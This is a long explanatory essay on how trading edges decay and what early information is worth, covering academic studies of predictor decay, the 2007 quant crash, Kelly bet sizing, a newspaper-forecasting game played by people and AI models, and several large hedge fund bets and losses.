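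Harvey credits the fund's long run of success partly to secrecy. People rarely leave Renaissance, which helps keep its ideas inside the firm, and the company has gone to court to protect them. Even so, he expects rivals with machine learning, plenty of data and low trading costs to eventually work out what its algorithms do.

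## How fast do edges disappear once others find them?

Secrecy doesn't fully protect an edge, because a trading pattern can stop working even if nobody copies it. The pattern may have been luck all along, or the market may have changed, for instance because a new kind of market maker responds differently to large orders. In other cases, the pattern may have been real until other traders found it and began moving the price first. A trader whose profits are shrinking should respond differently depending on the cause. If the pattern was luck, there is nothing to recover, but if rivals have crowded in, trading less may help, and the profits may return when the rivals leave.

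### Luck or competition?

If researchers test 1,000 worthless trading rules on the same old data and keep those with a t-statistic above 2, about 23 will pass. Those rules look profitable in the old data but on average earn nothing in new data. Real patterns are affected too, though less severely. They are more likely to pass the test if luck raised their past returns, so they tend to look better in the data where researchers found them than they do later.

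*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares strategies' simulated returns before launch with their live returns over the next six and twelve months. Live returns were lower on average in nearly every asset class. Part of that drop is mechanical, because a strategy usually does worse right after its best run.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of share returns from 80 studies in academic journals. For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best forecasts and betting against the fifth with the worst. They then split the results into three periods to separate the effects of luck and competition.

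| Period | Average length | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|
| The data used in the original study | 27 years | 0.58% |
| After that data ends, before publication | 4 years 8 months | 0.40% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 13 years | 0.26% |

After comparing each predictor with itself, they estimate that returns fell by 26% between the first period and the second, and by 58% between the first and the third. (The raw averages in the table give 31% and 55%.)

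Few traders know about a predictor before the study is published. If its return falls between the end of the study's data and publication, the most likely reason is that the original result was partly luck. Some traders will have read early drafts, though, so luck should explain a fall of at most 26%. Publication then explains at least the other 32 percentage points. This assumes that luck accounts for the same size of fall before and after publication, which seems reasonable.

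The drop in returns after publication suggests that at least some of these predictors' returns came from mispriced shares. If the returns were only a fair reward for bearing risk, investors who read about them would have no reason to change what they hold, and publication wouldn't lower the returns.

McLean and Pontiff also found signs that new traders arrived after publication. Trading volume rose in the shares that a predictor picks out, and investors bet more heavily against the ones it ranks worst. The predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as we would expect if the same funds were trading them all. Markets in general became harder to beat over these decades, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole drop in returns, which was still 53% after publication when McLean and Pontiff compared predictors with each other in the same month.

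The decline took a few years. In the first two years after publication, returns were about 0.2 percentage points a month below their original level, roughly the same as just before publication. In the third and fourth years, they were about 0.4 points below. The gap narrowed in the fifth year, so these yearly estimates are too noisy to give a precise speed.

When an edge shrinks by 58%, profit in dollars falls by more. Under the square-root law, a trade that keeps 42% of its edge keeps about 18% of its capacity and 7% of its peak profit.

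### What is left after trading costs

Those returns are before costs. Chen and Velikov (2023), in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, repeated the exercise with 204 predictors and subtracted half of the bid–ask spread (the gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices) each time a portfolio changed. They tested each predictor as originally published and in a cheaper version that traded less often or avoided shares with wide spreads. Another cheaper version held shares in proportion to company size, as a large fund would probably have to. The table gives average monthly returns after costs.

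| Period | As published | Cheaper version | Cheaper version, weighted by company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study's data | −0.07% | 0.44% | 0.35% |
| After publication | −0.01% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| After publication and after 2005 | −0.05% | 0.04% | −0.02% |

Careful trading keeps the average predictor profitable in the original data but makes little difference afterwards. Chen and Velikov start the last period in 2005 because electronic trading had changed the market by then. The remaining 0.04% is an overestimate, since the calculation leaves out market impact and the fee for borrowing shares to bet against them. Borrowing alone costs an average of 0.1–0.2% a month.

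Combining many predictors works better, but its returns have fallen too. The combinations made around 1.8% a month after costs before 2006, and the best of them has made around 0.2% since. Chen and Velikov don't conclude that the profits are all gone, and cite a more complex model that made 2.1% a month after costs from 1991 to 2014 if it could trade the shares of tiny companies. But more than half of that period was before 2006, and investors can't put much money into tiny companies.

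All of this evidence is about patterns that someone chose to publish. Secret patterns may last longer, but because they are secret, we have no comparable sample of them.

### Why some predictors fade faster

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, looked for features that investors could have used to identify in advance which predictors would fail. (Two of the three work at Capital Fund Management.) They rebuilt 72 published predictors, dropped those that had never worked well in their own tests, and found that the Sharpe ratios of the rest fell by 43% on average after publication.

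Publication year was the best warning sign of decay, explaining 30% of the differences between predictors. For each year later that a predictor was published, it lost another five percentage points of its original Sharpe ratio. The fitted line implies that a predictor published in 1990 kept all of its Sharpe ratio, one published in 2000 kept half, and one published in 2010 kept none.

The date fits both explanations. By 2010 more hedge funds were ready to copy a new idea, but researchers had also been searching the same data for longer and may have been finding more patterns that arose by chance. Falck and colleagues therefore added direct signs of copying and of luck. The signs of luck explained another 15% of the differences. Predictors did worse if their formula needed more than two operations or if their original success depended on a few extreme returns. Signs that a predictor would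 attract rivals, such as whether it traded large and liquid companies, explained almost nothing more. The decline also began about 18 months before publication, when drafts were already circulating, and Falck and colleagues think it may have been too fast to be caused by rivals' money.

They also tried the predictors in eight foreign markets, which the original researchers had mostly not searched. The typical predictor kept between 41% and 73% of its Sharpe ratio there, depending on how they adjusted for the smaller number of shares. The drop could mean luck had inflated the American results, or that global funds had already copied the predictors abroad.

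Falck and colleagues and McLean and Pontiff can both be right, because Falck and colleagues explain why some predictors' returns fell more than others, while McLean and Pontiff measure the average decline. If rivals had taken a third of the return from every predictor, competition would explain much of the average decline but none of the differences between predictors. The signs of competition are also indirect, since nobody recorded how much money followed each predictor. I would give more weight to McLean and Pontiff's before-and-after comparison when estimating the average decline, and to Falck and colleagues' results when deciding which new patterns to distrust.

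### The decline of fast trend-following

Trend-following is one of the oldest trading strategies, and plenty of money follows it. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?*, by Kurth, Eisler, Rej and Bouchaud, argues that crowding is nevertheless the wrong explanation when the strategy stops working. The study simulates trend-following on about 100 futures contracts on commodities, share indexes, currencies and government bonds. Each rule buys when a recent average price is higher than the average over a period four times as long.

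| Averaging periods | Sharpe ratio, 1995–2009 | Sharpe ratio, 2009–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 20 days | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 10 and 40 days | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 20 and 80 days | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 50 and 200 days | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so the drop for the fastest rule is about two standard errors, while the drop for the slowest is less than one and could easily be chance. The break is more convincing in a longer simulation starting in 1950, where the fastest rule's five-year Sharpe ratio was historically between 1 and 2.5 but close to zero after 2010.

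Kurth and colleagues give four reasons that a lack of capacity can't explain the failure of the fast rules. First, market impact takes only about 0.1 off the Sharpe ratio. Second, the rules fail even without costs. Third, trend-following funds' assets peaked in 2022, years after the rules stopped working. Fourth, futures became much easier to trade from 2018, while the funds' assets had stopped growing, so returns should have recovered, but they didn't.

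The rule's failure without costs doesn't by itself rule out competition, because the rule would fail in the same way if rivals bought earlier and the price jumped before the signal appeared. Kurth and colleagues answer that trend-followers' purchases push the price further in the direction of the trend, so more of these purchases should strengthen the pattern. Their case against crowding therefore depends partly on their theory of why trends exist.

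In that theory, trend-followers buy when a price rises, their buying raises it further, and the higher price attracts more trend-followers. This can continue only if they can buy quickly at a reasonable cost. Before 2008, many market makers were banks that could hold a position for hours or days. High-frequency firms, which try to end the day holding nothing, then took over much of the business. They tend to withdraw their offers when they detect a large, predictable buyer.

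How much this matters depends on the *tick*, the smallest step by which a contract's price can change. If ticks are large relative to the contract's normal price moves, many offers pile up at each price, and enough remain for a large buyer after the fast firms withdraw theirs. If ticks are small, the offers are spread thinly over many prices, and a large buyer soon runs out of them. According to the theory, trend-followers gave up on trading quickly in small-tick contracts, and the trends faded without their buying.

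The data fit this well. Kurth and colleagues ranked the contracts each month by tick size relative to volatility and split them in half. In the small-tick half, the Sharpe ratio fell from about 0.8 to about zero. In the large-tick half, it was about 1.4 before the break and stayed between 1.0 and 1.2 after it. Splitting the contracts by how easy they were to trade didn't separate the profitable ones from the unprofitable ones nearly as well. The small-tick contracts also kept making money when volatility was low, which is when their ticks are relatively large.

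Researchers who try several ways of dividing the same data may find a neat one by chance. This is less likely here because Kurth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the split within commodities, indexes and currencies. But they haven't observed the fast firms withdrawing in front of trend-followers, and they say a direct test would need those firms' own records. They also accept that capacity may still be a limit within the small-tick contracts. I think they make a strong case that trading costs weren't the cause, but their own explanation is plausible but unproven.

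If they are right, a fund that blamed crowding might have cut its positions and waited for rivals to leave, when the better response was to move to large-tick contracts or slower signals.

### August 2007

Crowding can also cause large losses in a few days. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative share funds suffered record losses while the wider market was fairly calm. The Wall Street Journal reported losses for the month of 8.7% at an unnamed Renaissance fund and 18% at a Highbridge fund. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

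The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the kind they thought such funds used. Every day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. Part of its profit is what a market maker earns for buying when others are in a hurry to sell.

This strategy's average daily return before costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in 2007. Nobody could have earned the 1995 figure, because it required trading almost 4,800 different stocks every day. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to growing competition, better technology and calmer markets. Investors still expected high returns, so funds borrowed more. To earn the same return as in 1998, a fund running this strategy in 2007 needed positions about 4.5 times as large for each dollar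 of its own capital.

The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday 7 August to Thursday 9 August, then gained 5.92% on Friday. With the extra borrowing, a fund would have lost about 31% in three days, then made back most of it on Friday if it still held its positions. Many funds had already cut their positions to limit their losses, so they missed much of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large funds closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage debt. To close its positions, a fund sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has bet against, which moves prices against every other fund with the same positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, causing further losses for the rest. The danger is the same as in Shleifer and Vishny's futures example, except that here many traders are in the same trade and their exits add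 to one another's losses.

Friday's rebound supports this account. If the patterns had stopped working, nothing would have caused prices to recover. Khandani and Lo also tested the strategy on data from August 1998, when Russia's default ruined several bond-trading funds, and found little or no effect. Far less money was invested in such strategies then.

A follow-up by Khandani and Lo (2008), with the same main title, used records of individual trades to date the selling more closely. The selling seems to have begun in July, with a short burst on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. Market makers then appear to have pulled back, starting on 8 August, just when the funds most needed someone to trade with. Khandani and Lo call these findings tentative because they never saw the funds' positions.

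A trader can't see other traders' positions, so a crowded strategy may look healthy until somebody has to close theirs. In that case, the strategy's past returns will make borrowing to invest in it seem safer than it is.

### Finding the next edge

Because edges fade, a trading firm's income depends on how quickly it finds new ones. Suppose each new edge makes $10 million in its first year and a third less each year after that. Over its lifetime it makes $30 million. A firm that finds one such edge every year will eventually earn $30 million a year, and one that finds two will earn $60 million, provided the edges are different enough not to compete. If the first firm stops searching, its income drops to $20 million the next year and to less than $9 million two years after that.

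A firm can therefore raise its profits by adding analysts even when it can't use more capital. The firm in this example may have reached that point, but a second research team could still double its income. That team might also notice sooner that an old edge has gone, or work out why.

Finding new edges gets harder, though. Falck and colleagues found that newer predictors tend to use more complicated formulas and lose more of their Sharpe ratio. Shared AI tools may add to the problem. *Trading with the Devil* (2025) reports a gradual decline in trading signals from TimesFM, a published forecasting model.

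More searching also turns up more rules that look profitable only by chance. If the extra analysts test 10,000 worthless rules instead of 1,000, about 230 will have a t-statistic above 2. Requiring a t-statistic above 3 would reduce that to about 13, but it would also reject many real edges that are weak or new. An edge with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.8 needs about 14 years of results to reach a t-statistic of 3. Adding analysts doesn't shorten that wait, so a firm often has to decide whether to trade an edge before it can be confident the edge is real.

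## How much can a trader earn who already knows the news?

The writer Nassim Taleb has conjectured that an investor who got the next day's news 24 hours early would go bust within a year, even though this would seem to be the best edge possible and the investor wouldn't need years of results to be confident in it. In November 2023 the investment firm Elm Wealth tested a version of this idea with real people and small sums of real money.

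### Trading with tomorrow's front page

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes an experiment in which the firm gave $50 each to 118 young adults trained in finance and showed them front pages of the Wall Street Journal with the market prices blacked out. For a Wednesday paper, which covered Tuesday's events, the players traded at Monday's closing prices and the game closed their positions at Tuesday's. They could bet on or against the S&P 500 share index and 30-year US government bonds, with up to 50 times their capital in each, and paid no trading costs.

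The game covered 15 days, one from each year between 2008 and 2022. About two thirds had an employment report or an announcement from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. All 15 were more volatile than a typical day.

The players guessed the market's direction correctly on 51.5% of about 2,000 trades. They were right on 56.2% of their bond trades but only 48.2% of their share trades. The average gain was 3.2%, which disappears if we count the debts of players who lost more than they had. About 45% of the players lost money and 16% went bust, while 20% reached the maximum payout of $100.

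Elm Wealth also invited five very successful traders from banks and hedge funds. They were right 63% of the time and finished with 2.3 times their starting money on average. The worst of them made 20%. They passed up about a third of the chances to trade and bet heavily on a few others.

The game covered only 30 market moves, two for each of 15 days, and everyone bet on the same ones. The 2,000 trades are therefore much weaker evidence about accuracy than trades on 2,000 separate market moves would be. The gap between the groups fits what we'd expect from experience, but a different 15 days might have given quite different percentages.

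### Why the news doesn't reveal the price move

Suppose tomorrow's paper reports that employers created 150,000 jobs last month. This is a sign of a strong economy if traders expected 100,000, but a disappointment if they expected 250,000. The price before the announcement already reflects what traders expect, so someone who sees the number early also needs to know what they expected.

The player also has to know what traders are worried about. A strong economy helps shares by raising companies' profits, but it may also hurt them by leading the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. The link between news and prices is simpler for bonds, because stronger growth and higher inflation both tend to push bond prices down. That is probably why the veterans were right on 71% of their bond trades and only 56% of their share trades. Several of the younger players said the front pages would have helped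 more if they had known what traders cared about at the time.

Elm Wealth came up with some simple rules, such as betting against bonds when most of the news pointed to a stronger economy or higher inflation. These would have been right about 60% of the time and multiplied a player's money by 2.4. But the firm already knew the answers from the game when it wrote the rules, so they would probably do worse on new days. The front pages also contain some hints that a real forecaster wouldn't get, because journalists often call an employment report "weak" when bonds rose after it, even if the numbers were mixed.

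### The Kelly rule

Someone with a real edge can still go bust by betting too much. The *Kelly rule*, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, gives the bet size that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. Take a bet that wins or loses the same amount and wins with probability *p*. Someone who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many bets, the growth rate per bet is

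p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

which is highest when **f = 2p − 1**.

A player who expects to be right 55% of the time should therefore stake 10% of their wealth. Elm Wealth assumes that shares move by about 1.75% on days like those in the game. To gain or lose 10% of their wealth on such a move, the player needs a position of about 5.7 times their wealth (0.10/0.0175). The table shows how $100 would grow over 100 of these trades with larger and smaller positions.

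| Position | Gain or loss per trade | Money left after 55 wins and 45 losses | Average over all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times capital | 5% | $146 | $165 |
| 5.7 times capital | 10% | $165 | $270 |
| 11.4 times capital | 20% | $99 | $724 |
| 20 times capital | 35% | $6 | $3,119 |

The average in the last column keeps rising because a few very lucky players would win enormous sums. A player with ordinary luck gains nothing by betting twice the Kelly size and loses nearly everything by betting 20 times their capital. Elm Wealth's players had more than 20 times their capital at risk on about 30% of the days they traded.

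Elm Wealth's figures suggest that accuracy mattered at least as much to the veterans' success as the size of their bets, which Elm Wealth mostly credits. If the younger players had always held 6 times their capital in shares and 8 times in bonds, none would have gone bust, but their average gain would have been only 10%. At their actual accuracy of 51.5%, the stake under the Kelly rule is just 3% of capital, which earns very little. At 63% accuracy it is 26%, and a player who made 20 such bets would typically about double their money. Varying the size of their bets also helped the veterans, though that requires some idea of which forecasts are likely to be right.

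### What the newspaper would be worth to a large fund

Six visitors to Elm Wealth's website played the game until they knew all the answers, then made the largest possible bet on every move. They started with $1 million of play money and finished with about $70.6 billion. To do this in real markets, they would have needed final positions of around $1 trillion or more in both shares and bonds, at the previous day's closing prices.

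The square-root law gives a rough idea of what would happen instead. Suppose people trade $100 billion a day in contracts on a share index, the index moves 1.75% a day, and Y is 1.

| Accuracy | Edge | Capacity | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 0.05% | $40 million | $7,000 |
| 55% | 0.18% | $440 million | $260,000 |
| 63% | 0.46% | $3 billion | $4.6 million |

A trader as accurate as the veterans could make over $1 billion a year from this one market if every day were this eventful. But compounding would stop early, because with leverage a $3 billion position needs only a few hundred million dollars of the trader's own capital, and any further capital would not increase profits. The table stops at 63% because a much more accurate trader would need to place orders too large for the law to be reliable.

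Elm Wealth estimates that an ordinary investor who would be right about 60% of the time, and whose orders don't move prices, should pay at most 21% of their wealth for 15 of these front pages. The game is useful for studying how people read news and size bets, but it had no trading costs and a maximum payout of $100, so it can't show how much a large trader could earn in the market. Players might also have done better with early news about individual companies.

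### The same test with AI models

In June 2026 Elm Wealth repeated the game with versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok (Bell, Haghani and White, 2026, *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*). Each model played ten rounds, starting from $1 million. Elm gave the models the text of the redacted front pages and told them to play as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American with all their savings at stake.

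The last column below is calculated from the results. For small edges, following the Kelly rule means sizing positions so that the volatility of the trader's wealth equals the Sharpe ratio of the bets. A daily Sharpe ratio of 0.31, for example, would justify daily volatility of 31%.

| Model | Directions right | Average final sum | Average share bet | Average bond bet | Daily volatility | Volatility under the Kelly rule |
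|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | $2.59 million | 10.8x | 7.8x | 33% | 31% |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | $1.47 million | 6.9x | 5.6x | 19% | 21% |
| Grok | 48.8% | $0.97 million | 11.9x | 11.3x | 35% | 12% |
| Gemini | 42.3% | $0.49 million | 11.7x | 11.2x | 39% | 2% |
| Claude, high reasoning | 67.9% | $3.34 million | 5.2x | 3.8x | 20% | 50% |
| ChatGPT, high reasoning | 62.6% | $2.76 million | 6.1x | 5.3x | 27% | 34% |
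| Gemini, high reasoning | 55.3% | $0.53 million | 14.6x | 17.6x | 53% | 16% |

Claude and ChatGPT predicted about as well as the human veterans. Gemini's high-reasoning version had an average daily return of 8.3% but still lost almost half its money. Its loss illustrates the Kelly rule, because wealth compounds at roughly the average return minus half the variance, which here is 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day.

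Bell and colleagues conclude that all four models took far too much risk. They reason that a typical wealthy investor takes a quarter to half as much risk as the Kelly rule prescribes. With a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3, such an investor would accept volatility of 7.5–15% a day, while the standard models had roughly 20–40%. US shares have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000, and one such move in the wrong direction would have wiped out a trader whose position was 11.9 times their capital.

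This criticism depends partly on the instructions. The standard versions of Claude and ChatGPT bet close to the Kelly amount, which is far too much for someone's life savings but about right for making money grow as fast as possible. Grok and Gemini bet too much by either standard. The high-reasoning Claude was arguably cautious enough, since its higher Sharpe ratio would justify volatility of 12.5–25% even for the wealthy investor.

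All four models could explain the Kelly rule when Bell and colleagues asked them to bet on a biased coin, but they didn't apply it well to shares and bonds. The researchers then had them read *The Missing Billionaires*, a book about bet sizing by Haghani and White. The models cut their average bets to between one and four times capital, and all four made money even though their accuracy barely changed. Bad bet sizing therefore seems fairly easy to correct, but forecasts are harder to improve.

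The accuracy figures are uncertain. Each model played the same 15 days ten times and often made similar bets each time, so ten rounds provide little more evidence than one. With 30 independent trades, accuracy from coin tosses would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the standard Claude's 60.7% is only a little more than one standard error above chance.

The models' training data may also have covered these days. Bell and colleagues told the models not to use market data and, except for Grok, checked their written reasoning for signs that they had. That check would catch reasoning that includes the date and the remembered price move, but it might miss a guess that was only influenced by training on accounts of that day. A test on days after the models' training ended would avoid this problem. It would also need newer models, since the best one here, Claude Opus 4.7, is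 no longer near the top.

### Stolen press releases

Between 2010 and 2015, a group of traders used early news about individual companies to trade in real markets. American companies send their earnings announcements to a newswire firm, usually several hours before the public sees them. Hackers broke into the three largest newswires and passed the announcements to the traders, who had until the market closed that afternoon to trade on them. Some of the traders were relatives or friends of the hackers, and others paid for access through a black-market website.

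*Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) puts the group's profits at more than $100 million. The group made more than $1 million over two days on each of several announcements. The traders bought and sold shares, options and contracts that pay the change in a share's price. Prosecutors charged more than 20 people.

Because the hackers had access to different newswires at different times, Akey and colleagues could compare companies whose newswire the hackers could read with companies whose newswire they couldn't. On the afternoon before an announcement, share prices predicted the earnings surprise much better in the first group than in the second. After the announcement, prices in the first group responded about 15% less to a surprise of a given size, because the traders had already put that much of the news into the price.

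The effect appeared only in shares that many institutions owned, which are easier to trade, and in companies that at least five analysts followed. Professional traders also seem to have noticed the unusual activity and traded in the same direction, so the group didn't cause all of the 15%. In the version of the study published in 2022, Akey and colleagues add that the group used the wording of the announcements as well as the numbers. Even so, Elm Wealth notes that the group was far from always right about how prices would react.

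If the group moved prices by only 15% of the eventual reaction, the most it could have made over the whole period is very roughly $200–800 million. A trader who knows the true value makes the most by buying until the price has moved halfway to it in Kyle's one-round model, or two thirds of the way under the square-root law. By moving prices only 15% of the way, the group would have made about half the maximum under Kyle's assumptions and about an eighth under the square-root law. This estimate is crude because the 15% average includes many announcements that the group never traded, and the group may have moved prices much further in those it did.

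This case is better evidence about large sums than the newspaper game, because the traders had to find sellers and their orders moved prices. But most of them were individuals using personal brokerage accounts, and they had to hide what they were doing. A large fund that had legally forecast the same earnings could have started buying days earlier and taken bigger positions.

The group also saw only some of the market's news. Akey and colleagues' sample contains 62,851 earnings announcements over six years, or about 10,500 a year. If advance knowledge of each had been worth $1 million, the total would be about $10 billion a year, somewhat more than Medallion made in 2018. The real figure could be much higher or lower, because most companies are too small to yield $1 million in an afternoon, while the largest could yield much more.

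### An AI analyst in 1990

A trader can also gain an advantage by using public information better. Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh tried to measure how much money mutual funds missed by not using it fully. As Walsh (2025) explains in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, their "AI analyst" learned from market data for 1980 to 1990 how 170 public variables related to later share returns. Then, each quarter from 1990 to 2020, it adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 US share funds.

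The program sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, it replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares that had better forecasts, and it moved money from the worst holdings into an index fund. It changed about half of each portfolio in a typical quarter. At the end of each quarter, the researchers reset the portfolio to what the human manager held, so the program never had to invest its earlier gains.

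The human managers had produced an average of $2.8 million in alpha a quarter. The AI analyst added another $17.1 million and beat 93% of the managers over their funds' lifetimes. Most of its forecasting power came from simple variables, such as a company's size and the dollar value of trading in its shares, which it combined in complicated ways. McKenna (2025) reports in *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager* that when deHaan and colleagues let it choose portfolios freely, it did just as well and put 42% of the money into index funds.

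The simulation kept each fund at its original size, as CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025) points out. McKenna gives average fees of $3.6 million a quarter. If funds charged 1–1.5% a year, the average fund managed about $1.0–1.4 billion, and the additional $68 million a year equaled about 5–7% of its assets.

DeHaan and colleagues interpret the $17.1 million as a measure of the cost of processing public information. The data were free, but a fund would have had to hire many more analysts to find the same patterns. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about costly research. But part of the gain must be hindsight. The program used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees and didn't exist in 1990, so a fund at that time couldn't have done this research however much it spent.

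The simulation doesn't show that $228 billion a year was available, or $68 million for each of the 3,337 funds. Many of the funds existed at different times. More importantly, the simulation gave the program to one fund at a time and left everybody else's trades unchanged. If a hundred $1 billion funds had used it together, they would have followed the same forecasts and wanted to replace around $50 billion of shares in the same quarter. Their buying would have raised the prices of the shares they all wanted.

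One of the researchers, deHaan, told McKenna that "as soon as everybody starts using it, the game changes." Another, Noh, told Walsh that much of the advantage would go away if every investor had the tool.

Real funds that use machine learning compete with others that use it too. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* (Zhang, 2025) measured how closely US funds' trades matched a neural network's forecasts. The tenth of funds that matched them most closely beat the tenth that matched them least by 2.4–3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. This is roughly half the gain in the simulation, though Zhang compares funds with each other rather than with their own past portfolios. Some of the gap between the two groups may also come from better managers adopting machine learning sooner.

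## Can a few very large bets escape these limits?

Most of the traders described so far hold a position for days or weeks and pay for market impact each time they replace it. A trader with a forecast about a whole industry or currency can build one large position, hold it for a year, and pay for market impact only when entering and exiting it.

The share-index market in the newspaper example has $100 billion of trading a day and daily moves of 1.75%. A trader there with a one-day edge of 0.18% had a capacity of $440 million. Suppose another trader correctly expects the index to return 20% more than normal over the next year. If they buy $100 billion of it at a participation rate of 2%, they need 50 trading days, and the impact under the square-root law is 1.75%. Even if they pay that twice, they can expect to make more than $16 billion.

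Researchers have confirmed the law only for positions up to a tenth of that size, relative to daily volume, so the figure is very rough. The forecast is also far better than almost anyone's. With daily volatility of 1.75%, random moves over a year have a standard deviation of about 28%, so even this trader would lose money about a quarter of the time.

### Two bets that worked

In 1992 Britain had promised to keep the pound above about 2.78 German marks, although it was in recession and needed lower interest rates than Germany's. George Soros's Quantum Fund, where Stanley Druckenmiller ran the trade, sold about $10 billion worth of pounds that it had borrowed or promised to deliver later. On 16 September the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. Britain stopped defending the pound that evening, the pound fell, and the fund made about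 $1 billion.

A $10 billion order would normally move the price a long way. But the Bank of England had to buy pounds at the floor price from anyone who offered them, so selling had almost no effect on the price until the Bank stopped defending the floor. The Treasury later estimated the cost to Britain at £3.3 billion. Few markets have a buyer who must pay a fixed price. Soros also risked fairly little, because a currency stuck at its floor was unlikely to rise much if the defence succeeded.

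John Paulson's bet against US mortgages was larger. His funds bought *credit default swaps*, contracts in which one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a bond defaults. In 2006 it cost roughly 1% a year to insure the riskier bonds backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. At that price, $100 million a year bought insurance on $10 billion of bonds. Paulson's firm made about $15 billion in 2007, almost twice what Medallion made in its best year, and he personally made nearly $4 billion.

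The funds could lose no more on the swaps than the premiums they paid, so they could buy early and wait. They also needed people to sell them the insurance, and banks were keen to find sellers. Goldman Sachs arranged one such deal, called Abacus, in which Paulson's firm made about $1 billion and the investors on the other side lost about the same amount.

### A forecast about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024, predicting that AI would advance much faster than most people expected. He then started a hedge fund of the same name. The fund began with a reported $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026).

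The fund bought shares in companies that supply AI developers with memory chips, data centres and power. It bet against software companies, which Aschenbrenner expected AI to replace. It also owned a large stake in Anthropic, then a private company, and it borrowed heavily. These are its reported returns for 2026, after fees:

| Period | Return | Value of $100 invested on 1 January |
|---|---|---|
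| January to May | about 270% | $370 |
| January to June | 439% | $539 |
| July alone | −67% | $178 |
| January to September | 88.5% | $189 |

The figures come from investor letters and unnamed sources, as reported in Barchart's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Situational Awareness Surpasses $20 Billion* (2026), AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026), Sen and Saini (2026) and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). They are consistent, since losing 67% of $539 leaves $178, which matches the fund's statement at the end of July that it was still up 80% for the year. But anyone who invested on 1 July had lost two thirds of their money by August.

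In July investors began to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and chip shares had their worst month since 2002. The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* (2026) reports that most of the shares the fund owned fell by over 30%, while the software companies it had bet against rose by a similar amount. The bets against software, which should have protected the fund in a general fall, added to its losses.

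The fund's banks made *margin calls*, which are demands for more cash or collateral when a borrower's positions lose value. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account of what followed. Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders who had worked out what he owned bet against the same shares. He tried to sell $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake, but the deal failed. On 30 July the hedge fund Citadel bought most of his public shares for more than 10% below their market price, and he used the money to repay the banks.

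Valyu's newsletter *Situationally Unaware* (2026), which is less reliable than the news reports, puts the sale at about $16 billion. It also cites the data firm S3 Partners, which blamed the losses on crowded, concentrated positions, not on short sellers deliberately targeting the fund. Either way, other traders could guess what the fund would have to sell.

### How big was the fund?

Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, say Situational Awareness had well over $20 billion before the crash, while Son and Roytburg say it had $45 billion.

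The $45 billion probably includes shares that the fund bought with borrowed money. The fund had just over $20 billion after its gains to the end of May, and the table implies that it gained about 46% in June, which would bring it to around $30 billion. A 67% loss would then leave about $10 billion, which is what Son reports remained. If investors had owned the full $45 billion, the same loss would have left $15 billion. An inflow of new money could also explain the $45 billion, as could a jump in early July, though chip shares had already peaked in June.

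If so, investors lost about $20 billion in July. The Free Press reports a loss of $35 billion, but that is the drop from $45 billion to $10 billion, so it would include shares the fund sold to repay its loans. If nobody added or withdrew money during the year, the fund started 2026 with about $5.6 billion and was still more than $4 billion ahead after the crash.

Roytburg says that the fund borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, but it can't have borrowed that much against its whole portfolio. At three to one, a 25% fall in the shares it held would have wiped it out. They fell by more than that, and the fund kept a third of its capital. About a third of its holdings were stakes in private companies, and it probably borrowed mostly against part of the rest. A $20 billion loss on price moves of around 30% suggests total bets of about $65 billion, or a little over twice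 its capital.

### Who else lost, and what happened next

The trading firm Jane Street, which had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion in July. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes the whole loss to the firm's exposure to the fund. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, say that bad bets on Asian shares also contributed.

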